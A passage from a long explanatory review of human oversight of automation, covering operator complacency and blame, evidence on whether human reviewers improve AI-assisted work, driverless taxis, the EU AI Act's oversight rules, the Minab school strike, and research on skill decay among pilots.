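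Carsten and Martens have a similar concern about a Tesla display that drew the lane markings and surrounding vehicles the car had detected. The display may reassure drivers, but drivers who have to be ready to intervene need to know what the car has missed. They can find that out only by comparing the screen with the road, which means spending more time looking at the screen. Carsten and Martens conclude that the display is better at building trust than at preparing drivers to act. They suggest that drivers who trust the car too little might be safer, because they stay attentive.

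### What an official standard asks for

Official guidance combines the feedback argument with Bainbridge's. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the agency's 2003 design standard, calls for each system to keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output. Designers should keep the number of modes small and must make failures unmistakable. A system that has run for a long time without incident should show that it is still monitoring. New automation must pass tests in both normal operation and failure.

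The FAA also requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, reasoning that nobody can stay aware of a system by watching it passively. It recommends no more than 20 minutes of pure monitoring at a time, and periods of manual control to maintain skills and attention. These rules cover how work is divided between people and automation as well as what the display shows, so the FAA evidently did not expect feedback alone to be enough.

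The advice on trust contains a conflict that design cannot fully remove, because constant reliability may make users complacent, but nobody would make a machine less reliable to keep them alert. The FAA instead wants designers to correct the belief that automation is perfect and to make sure users understand when it is likely to become unreliable.

### The user experience argument

Human-factors standards mostly cover whether people can do a task safely and efficiently. User experience design also considers how the work feels, such as whether it is interesting and whether people feel in control. *User Experience in an Automated World* (Palanque, Campos and colleagues, 2019) sets out the topics for a conference panel on automation. Philippe Palanque, a computer scientist who works on cockpits and satellite control, calls user experience a "second class citizen" in safety-critical systems,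 where designers concentrate on overall safety. Virpi Roto, a professor of experience design, thinks AI is taking industry back to the 1970s, with employees once again serving the computers. The paper cites a systematic literature review that found very little research on user experience in automated work.

The panel's questions overlap with Bainbridge's. The panel asks how to keep operators vigilant, how to let them foresee what the automation will do, how to make sure they can take over, and how to stop highly qualified people from losing interest. It gives no data on these questions and does not discuss trust. Its only point about skill is that robots working alongside people in small factories require specialised knowledge. One panellist, Torkil Clemmensen, doubts whether researchers should keep talking about a "user experience" of robots that workers are supposed to collaborate with.

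In *Automation Experience at the Workplace*, Baldauf, Fröhlich and colleagues (2021) propose that automated systems indicate what they have detected and what they will do next, and show live information about their reliability to prevent too much or too little trust. They also want designers, most of whom they say now aim only for efficiency and safety, to make meaningful work a goal. By this they mean work that lets people feel successful, solve interesting problems and contribute something worthwhile.

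This paper is also a call for research, written to announce a workshop, and reports no experiment. In *Engaging with Automation*, Baldauf, Fröhlich and colleagues (2022) planned another workshop, which was also meant to produce research ideas. Bergqvist et al. (2024) still described technology's influence on work engagement as understudied. User experience researchers have therefore identified a plausible gap but have not shown that filling it would reduce skill loss, misplaced trust or poor awareness.

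### How design is supposed to help

Design affects awareness most directly. An operator who can see the machine's mode, its next action and any trend in its corrections has less to work out and can start diagnosing a fault sooner. More interesting work should also help by giving the operator a reason to keep looking. *Boredom in the Workplace*, a research review, found that boredom is closely related to vigilance, attention management and task performance, although it called for experiments that better reflect real boring jobs.

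On this view, live information about a machine's reliability will let people trust it appropriately, relying on it where it does well and checking it where it does badly. This requires the machine to detect when it is unreliable. The *Royal Majesty*'s system could have displayed a prominent warning that it had lost its signal, but a language model may have no such clear sign that its answer is wrong.

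Skill is harder to protect through design. A display that keeps causes and effects visible might preserve some of an operator's sense of how the process should behave, but it gives the operator no practice in controlling the process. To provide that practice, designers have to give operators part of the task, as the FAA recommends, and this changes the division of work that Bainbridge criticised.

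Operators may still be practising the wrong skills. Lee and Seppelt report that 75% of the items on a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators tested skills that newer equipment had automated. The equipment let operators track more ships, so they needed to be better at interpreting the traffic and understanding the automation. The exam covered these skills much less, and good design on the bridge would not have corrected that.

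### Engagement and ease

Designers often try to make systems easier to use, which can also make them less engaging. An AI assistant might draft a report that the user can accept with a single button, leaving the user little reason to think about the contents. If the assistant asks for the user's own view first, the work takes longer and may be more annoying, but the user has to consider the problem. The FAA says that automated tasks should be easier than the manual tasks they replace, and that users must keep a meaningful part in the work.

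The timing of the reduction in work also matters. Lee and Seppelt use the term "clumsy automation" for machines that make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. A flight management system, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route, reduces pilots' work during level cruise, when they already have little to do. Before landing, they may have to reprogram it while also carrying out landing procedures and talking to air traffic control. A pilot could find such a system pleasant for most of the flight and still be overloaded before landing.

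How much thought a design should demand depends on how much time the operator has. Carsten and Martens prefer "reflexes" to "reflection" in cars, because slow reasoning can be dangerous when a driver has to take over. But a doctor considering an AI diagnosis usually has more time, and the easiest response is to accept the diagnosis. An interface that supports quick, effortless action could therefore help the driver but make the doctor less careful.

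Engaging designs can fail too. A lively display may distract a driver from the road. Workers may also enjoy using a system without getting better at catching its mistakes, so a satisfaction survey can't replace tests of skill, reliance and awareness. Shared control, in which driver and machine steer together, would keep drivers involved without making them do all the work. But de Winter and colleagues, who have debated the idea in their classes for ten years, still disagree about whether it solves the problems of automation.

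## The view that these labels blame the operator

Bainbridge blamed the division of work and Norman blamed poor feedback, but both accepted that operators of automated systems lose track of what is happening. Other researchers object to the terms specialists use for this. They argue that "complacency" and "loss of situational awareness" sound like causes of an accident but only redescribe it, and imply that the operator was at fault.

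The dispute over blaming operators is older than these labels. *Perspectives on Human Error* recounts that in 1947, investigators of military air accidents blamed pilot error because the aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them, and the necessary information had been available in the cockpit. Fitts and Jones studied how pilots used their instruments and controls, and found systematic reasons why pilots misjudged a situation or did something they had not intended. If many pilots confuse the same two levers, for example, moving one lever will help more than replacing the pilots.

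### Renaming the outcome

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued in *Human factors and folk models* that human-factors researchers were prone to treating folk models, or everyday explanations of behaviour, as science. Their main example was complacency. They complained that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things that researchers can measure. Suppose a pilot misses a falling fuel reading and an investigator attributes this to complacency. If the word only means that the pilot did not monitor closely enough, the investigator has restated the event. It would be more useful to know how often the pilot looked at the gauge, what else needed attention, and how fast the reading was falling.

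They also argued that no evidence can count against such an explanation. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats a warning about circular reasoning from another researcher, John Flach. An investigator says that a pilot lost awareness because of complacency, then cites the loss of awareness as evidence of the complacency. This kind of explanation can be given for any accident, because its only evidence is the event it explains.

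They also complained that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. British rail investigators attributed 75% of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 partly to "complacency and over familiarity", although these workers were keeping clear of trains, not supervising a machine. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports the figure and warns that the word may have been a convenient label.

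Dekker regards "loss of situational awareness" as a judgement people make in hindsight. After an accident, anyone can pick out the few facts that mattered and show that the crew did not know them, even though those facts were then among hundreds that might have mattered.

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to rely less on inferred states of mind and study what people do. This would make claims easier to check, but it would lose information about how people understood what they saw. Eye movements can show that a pilot looked at a gauge, but not how the pilot interpreted it. A pilot who did not look needs different help from one who looked and misunderstood.

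### The Boeing 737 MAX and human variability

Twenty years later, the same two researchers considered a case in which paying more attention would not have given pilots the information they needed. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added the software to smooth out differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, so that regulators would certify it more easily. The company insisted that pilots moving from the earlier models needed no further training. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed. This was true at the time of the first crash, but Boeing disclosed the software before the second.

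The pilots on the first flight had poor situational awareness by Endsley's definition, because they could see the nose dropping but could not know why, or what the aircraft would do next. The description is correct but a poor explanation, because they could not have learned about software they had never heard of by watching the displays more closely.

Hollnagel and Dekker conclude more broadly that variation in how people work keeps systems running, although human-factors specialists tend to treat it as a weakness to be removed through training, procedures, design or automation. Hollnagel and Dekker use the term "work-as-imagined" for the picture designers and managers have of how people do a job. It always differs from "work-as-done", which is how people actually do the job, and workers make up the difference.

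Their example comes from a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring heart-bypass patients. As supplied, it did not let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and rearranged the display. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up again every time. A rule against changing the display would have made the teams' work more uniform but left them less able to see a patient's blood pressure fall.

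The example shows people rescuing a poor design, but it doesn't show how often such adaptations help or do harm. The senior officers of the *Crown Princess* were also adapting when they raised the steering limit to silence an alarm. Accident reports overrepresent harmful adaptations, since few people write a report when an improvised fix works. Hollnagel and Dekker do want to keep variation within acceptable limits, but not by enforcing rules. Their argument also makes skill decay more worrying, because people must understand a machine to work around its faults safely.

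### How often a sensible person would look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a more precise objection in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals, when the behaviour may be "the fault of poor systems design". They proposed calling operators complacent only if they look less often than an ideal monitor, who divides attention between tasks as well as possible.

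Even an ideal monitor can miss faults. Suppose an automated process goes wrong about once in 1,000 hours, at a random moment. Each look at its display loses 1 unit of value by taking attention from other work, and an unnoticed fault does 300 units of harm a minute. Someone who looks every 20 minutes will look 3,000 times in 1,000 hours and notice the average fault after 10 minutes.

| Time between looks | Cost of looking | Cost of the average fault | Total per 1,000 hours |
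| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| 20 minutes | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 40 minutes | 1,500 | 6,000 | 7,500 |

Twenty minutes is the best interval between looks. In general, the best interval is the square root of 2*c*/(*λk*), where *c* is the loss from taking one look, *λ* is the number of faults per minute and *k* is the loss from each minute's delay. Yet a fault that begins just after a look will go unnoticed for almost 20 minutes. If an experimenter counts a fault as missed after 5 minutes, this rational monitor will miss three faults in four.

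An operator who checks the machine only every 40 minutes is complacent by this test, even if nothing goes wrong. But if engineers made the machine four times as reliable, 40 minutes would become the best interval and the same habit would be sensible. Faults would be rarer, but each would on average go unnoticed for twice as long as under the old best interval.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of reasoning to data from an earlier flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated. In this model, unlike the example above, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, as one would expect if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas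 growing complacency should have made it worse. Complacency is therefore a doubtful explanation for their poor monitoring.

The test is hard to apply outside a laboratory because it requires a fault rate, which nobody knows for a machine that has never failed, and a judgment of how much harm each minute of delay does. An airline and its passengers might disagree about that harm, and therefore about whether a pilot had been complacent.

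### The 2008 reply

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the critics in 2008. They were also defending their own four-stage scheme of automation, which the critics had dismissed as "abracadabra". They argued that a large body of experiments supports the ideas of situational awareness, trust and mental workload (how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up). Researchers can measure each one through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish it from performance. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the ideas are falsifiable and help to predict performance.

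For experiments, this answers the charge of circularity. A researcher can pause a simulation before a fault appears and ask the pilots how much fuel is in each tank. Whether their answers are right doesn't depend on what happens next, and the researcher chose the questions without hindsight. If pilots who answer well find the fault no sooner than those who answer badly, the prediction has failed. An accident investigator can't take this measurement. Unless recordings or interviews show what the crew knew, the investigator has to infer it from the outcome, and Flach's warning still applies.

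Researchers still dispute how well awareness predicts performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a defence of the field, says that the 2008 reply "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 paper. It also rejects work by Bakdash and colleagues, who reported that measures of awareness correlate poorly with performance. If Bakdash and colleagues are right, the measures are less useful than their supporters believe. But their result would also show that the claim that awareness predicts performance is falsifiable, contrary to what Dekker and Hollnagel said.

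The reply is a weaker defence of the concept of complacency, the main example in the 2004 paper. Measuring how much a pilot trusts the autopilot does not show how often the pilot should have checked it, so Moray and Inagaki's objection stands. Better laboratory measurement also cannot control how investigators and courts use the terms.

### Who takes the blame

In 2014, De Winter suggested that researchers could treat situational awareness as a name for whatever their tests measure, without claiming that it corresponds to anything real. Dekker called this an "ethical cop-out" because people outside the laboratory treat it as a real cause. According to one count he cites, 85% of Australian air-safety investigators' reports from 1996 mentioned a loss of situational awareness. In a criminal case over an accident that killed two people, prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situational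 awareness and had therefore been negligent. Dekker thinks researchers share responsibility for such uses. But prosecutors can also allege negligence without the term, so the case does not prove that it changed the verdict.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can be blamed even when no one uses these labels. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation.

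One of her cases is Three Mile Island. The accident began when maintenance workers tried to clear a clogged filter and accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed, letting more water drain away. The operators had to infer the level of cooling water from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the filter was causing problems and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

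Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation from the choices of designers, managers and regulators. She fears that people in self-driving cars will be blamed in the same way. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges. Elish's evidence comes from a few well-known accidents and the news coverage of them, so it shows how blame can fall on the nearest person but not how often it does.

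### What changes in an investigation

An investigator who accepts the critique still records that someone missed a danger, but must also explain why the person's actions made sense at the time. In 2015, a train nearly hit a team of British track workers who were walking back to their site after lunch. They had not arranged for trains to stop, and all agreed that complacency had played a part. Earlier, they had walked the other way with trains running, and nothing had happened.

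Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose approach the rail investigators considered, suggests asking whether people failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Training may help workers who failed to see it. If they accepted it, investigators should find out what they gained, such as saving the time needed to arrange a stoppage. The investigators recommended that the rail company review its training in judging risk and in challenging unsafe decisions. But they had also found that, in more than half of the incidents they analysed, conditions on site had changed since managers planned the work, and training the workers would not change the planning.

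Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers such questions before an accident, including what obstacles their managers create. Employers can then make the safe choice easier. *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?* gives the example of airlines that promise not to question a pilot who breaks off a landing.

The same approach applies to errors in AI-assisted work. Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 100 AI-drafted scan reports an hour to approve, and a proper check takes three minutes, so the doctor can check only 20. If nothing distinguishes the wrong reports from the right ones, about four errors in five will get through, however careful the doctor is. If an incident report gave "automation bias" as the cause, the hospital would probably remind the doctor to be vigilant, which would not give the doctor more time to check.

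Investigators may also have better evidence here than they had in older accidents, because software can record which scans a doctor opened and for how long. They can then compare the doctor's checking with what the workload allowed, instead of inferring carelessness from the missed error. If the log shows 20 careful checks, the hospital has to reduce the workload or accept the errors. If it shows five, investigators still have to find out what the doctor was doing for the other 45 minutes.

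## The view that the human fallback should be removed

A doctor who has time to check only 20 of every 100 AI-drafted reports is a weak safeguard. The hospital could give the doctor more time, or it could consider whether to keep requiring the doctor's approval. If people can't watch a reliable machine closely, lose the skill to take over from it, and can't judge decisions that are better than their own, keeping them as a backup may do more harm than good.

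Part of the harm is delay, since the doctor's review holds up correct reports as well as wrong ones. The doctor will also change some correct reports to wrong ones. And the doctor's signature can falsely reassure people. Patients assume someone has checked their scan, and the software's makers may test it less thoroughly because they expect a doctor to catch what they miss.

### When a reviewer makes results worse

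Whether a reviewer helps depends partly on how accurate the machine is. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans, and a doctor reviewing its answers corrects 60% of the errors but overturns 2% of the correct answers.

| Program's error rate | Errors without the doctor | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Errors with the doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 180 | 580 |
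| 2% | 200 | 120 | 196 | 276 |

The same doctor prevents 420 errors with the weaker program but adds 76 with the better one, because the better program leaves few errors to correct and many correct answers that the doctor can wrongly change. The doctor's review prevents as many errors as it adds when the program's error rate is about 3.2%. But errors may not be equally bad. If the errors the doctor corrects are mostly missed tumours and the errors the doctor adds mostly lead to unnecessary follow-up scans, the review could be worth keeping even with the better program.

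Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of the typical spread in performance.

People and AI working together tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, and better than people alone where people were better than the AI. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, describes an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

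The people judging reviews did much better with the AI than without it, so a company that now relies on people would gain by adding the AI, and would gain slightly more by using the AI alone.

AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so these results are a historical baseline. If the pattern still holds, better AI should make the loss more common, because AI now outperforms people on more tasks. The experiments also mostly tested people who took advice on one case after another, so they are weaker evidence about a pilot who waits years for a single failure.

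People can improve on a machine that is better than they are if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI systems made for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed the two were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. The study supports keeping human judgement, though not necessarily as a final check, since it pooled separate diagnoses rather than showing doctors the AI's answer and asking them to approve it.

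### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the best-documented record of operating without a human fallback in the vehicle. Its taxis drive themselves in certain areas and under certain conditions, with nobody at the wheel.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. Companies had to report even minor scrapes to the federal regulator, whereas drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant records from the companies' reports for 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these crashes, over about 50 million miles.

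Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, based on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report, and on mileage that Waymo supplied.

Waymo's figures cover more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. The company reports that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. The first figure amounts to 47 fewer crashes, about 3 instead of about 50.

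Safety figures for a single city can rest on very few crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, where Waymo had none. A typical driver would also have had none over that distance about 30% of the time.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on how companies classify their crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little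 of the difference.

All of these comparisons favour Waymo, and they are good evidence that its cars can manage without a person at the wheel. But they compare the cars with ordinary drivers rather than with the same cars carrying someone ready to take over, so they do not show whether such a person would have prevented some of the remaining crashes or caused others. Even 220 million miles is too few for a firm comparison of deaths, because Americans die on the roads at a rate of slightly more than one per 100 million miles.

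Waymo's record also does not apply to other systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulations and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's commercial competitors because those companies do not publish their mileage.

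### Where the people go

A driverless taxi still depends on people elsewhere. When a Waymo car meets something its software can't interpret, such as a confusing road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers the question or suggests a route, while the software keeps control of the car. Remote staff therefore don't need the quick, precise control skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose, but they have to make sense of a scene they have only just started looking at.

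There are also far fewer remote staff than there would be drivers, which becomes a problem when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a junction with unlit signals as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation first. So many requests arrived together that the remote staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

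Stopping or pulling over is not always safe for a driverless car. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait as Waymo's cars could, so removing its pilots would require automation that could land it after almost any failure.

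People also have to maintain the cars and correct the software. Norman had wanted automation to be either less intelligent or more intelligent, and driverless taxis take the more intelligent approach, which puts more of the burden on designers. Because the cars share the same software, one mistake can affect all of them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars to correct software that had allowed some of them to pass stopped school buses. However, a software update can correct a whole fleet faster than anyone could change the habits of thousands of drivers.

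Someone must still answer for the harm that remains after the human operator is removed. Deciding who is responsible might be simpler, because the company would no longer have an employee to take the blame, a role Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". But injured people would need a law that makes the company liable, and records that let them find out what its machine did.

### What the law requires

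Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

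The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The deadline for other high-risk systems, such as AI in certain regulated products, is in 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

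Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do. An overseer may have an override button but too little time or information to know when to press it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, just as urging people to pay attention didn't help in Mackworth's experiments.

A company might also keep a person in the process only to satisfy the law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, so a lender could try to escape the restriction by having an employee approve each one. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even when the lender formally makes the final decision.

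### The strike on a school in Minab

The AI Act does not cover military systems, where a formal human decision can matter most. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that runs on software from Palantir.

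Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings when Newsweek published O'Connor's article on 26 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the investigation was almost finished but officials would withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections.

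*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, which officials involved in the unpublished review gave to Bloomberg. US databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although builders appear to have walled the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The military then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

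Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software failed. After the strike, it added features that check the intelligence on a target for inconsistencies.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who put more of the blame on people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts CNN's sources as saying that staff, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If this is right, a missing alert was not the whole problem.

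David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, having a person decide did not protect the school. Semafor explains that reviewers who had only the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They may also not have had time to look further. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target.

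But removing the reviewers would not have saved the school, because Maven had the same outdated record. A useful check would have needed different information, such as a recent satellite image or the school's own website, and someone with the time and authority to act on it. The Decoder reports a suggestion that software could compare records with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

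Before the strike, according to Torpey, the Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing harm to civilians by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at the command responsible for Iran had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site before the launch. The strike is poor evidence that human checks are useless, because the check most likely to have helped did not take place.

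Accountability for the deaths also matters. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible, and compares the Minab strike with US strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021.

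Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Such checks depend on records that may not exist. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reported that after a man's death in US strikes on Iraq and Syria in 2024, a military spokesperson said it was impossible to tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

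## How fast unused skills fade, and whether practice keeps them

A human fallback is useful only if the person can still do the task. Bainbridge expected that operators who mostly watch a machine would lose that ability (skill decay) and that later generations would never gain it (never-skilling). Psychologists have studied skill decay since the early twentieth century, usually by training people in a task, leaving them without practice for a while, and testing them again. Studying never-skilling requires comparing people who learned with the machine to people who learned without it, and few of the studies below do this.

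### What people forget when they stop

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined 178 results covering 8,719 people. They measured loss in standard deviations to compare tests with different scales. People retested within a day had lost nothing. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was about 1.3 standard deviations. Someone who had been average at the end of training would then do about as well as the bottom tenth of newly trained people.

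People lost more skill on mental tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical ones (0.75). They also lost more on tasks scored for accuracy (1.00) than on tasks scored for speed (0.32). An operator who is out of practice may therefore act almost as fast as before but make more mistakes.

The pattern behind these averages is uneven. Half the results came from gaps of one day to one week, where the average loss was already 1.0. For gaps of one to three months it was only 0.65, perhaps because those studies used different tasks. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data, and many used artificial tasks that people had little reason to remember.

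Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads. Such rehearsal seems to protect mental skills more than physical ones, so an operator who thinks through the task while a machine does it might keep more mental skill than these figures suggest.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results, all for skills with a physical component. People who did not use a skill lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months if the test measured accuracy, and after about 13 months if it measured speed. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), which analysed a very similar set of studies, found that accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks but only about 0.05 on real ones, such as surgery, flying and sport. Occasional chances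 to do the task seemed to slow the decline.

Tatel warns that studies understate the initial skill loss when they average several attempts after a long break, because people usually do poorly on the first attempt but improve quickly. A pilot who has to take over in an emergency may get only one attempt.

Skills learned for work may fade less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results and found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. Employers have no single timetable for scheduling refresher courses.

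Nearly all of this research concerns people who stopped doing a task or did it very rarely. Operators of automated systems often keep doing parts of the task, and they can follow the machine as it does the rest.

### Flying by hand and thinking ahead

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in aircraft with a computer that follows a programmed route. All of them had once trained to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Only two still practised this at least sometimes.

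The pilots' handling skills were mostly intact. As they approached the airport area with both aids off, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned height in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. Neither this difference nor the effect of recent practice was statistically significant.

The pilots also had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, but in only 2 of 32 when both aids were off. Casner and colleagues suspect that the autothrottle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes trouble when the autopilot is off. If so, Norman's criticism of design explains some of these errors better than lost skill does.

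The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacon, which none of them still practised, instead of by computer. Almost all remembered how to tune the radio and reach the beacon. But 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, 6 then failed to fly the published heading, and 3 descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The others had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

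The researchers then switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what to do. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height by following it, although other altimeters in the cockpit were correct. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 pilots triggered the warning of an approaching stall, in which the wings lose lift. Half of them triggered it at least four times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should, but only 5 added power.

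Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues think this training may cover only a few familiar faults, which would teach pilots to recognise those faults but not how to diagnose new ones.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots who follow the computer's work may remember the task better because they keep rehearsing it in their heads, but the correlations would be the same if some pilots were just less attentive that day.

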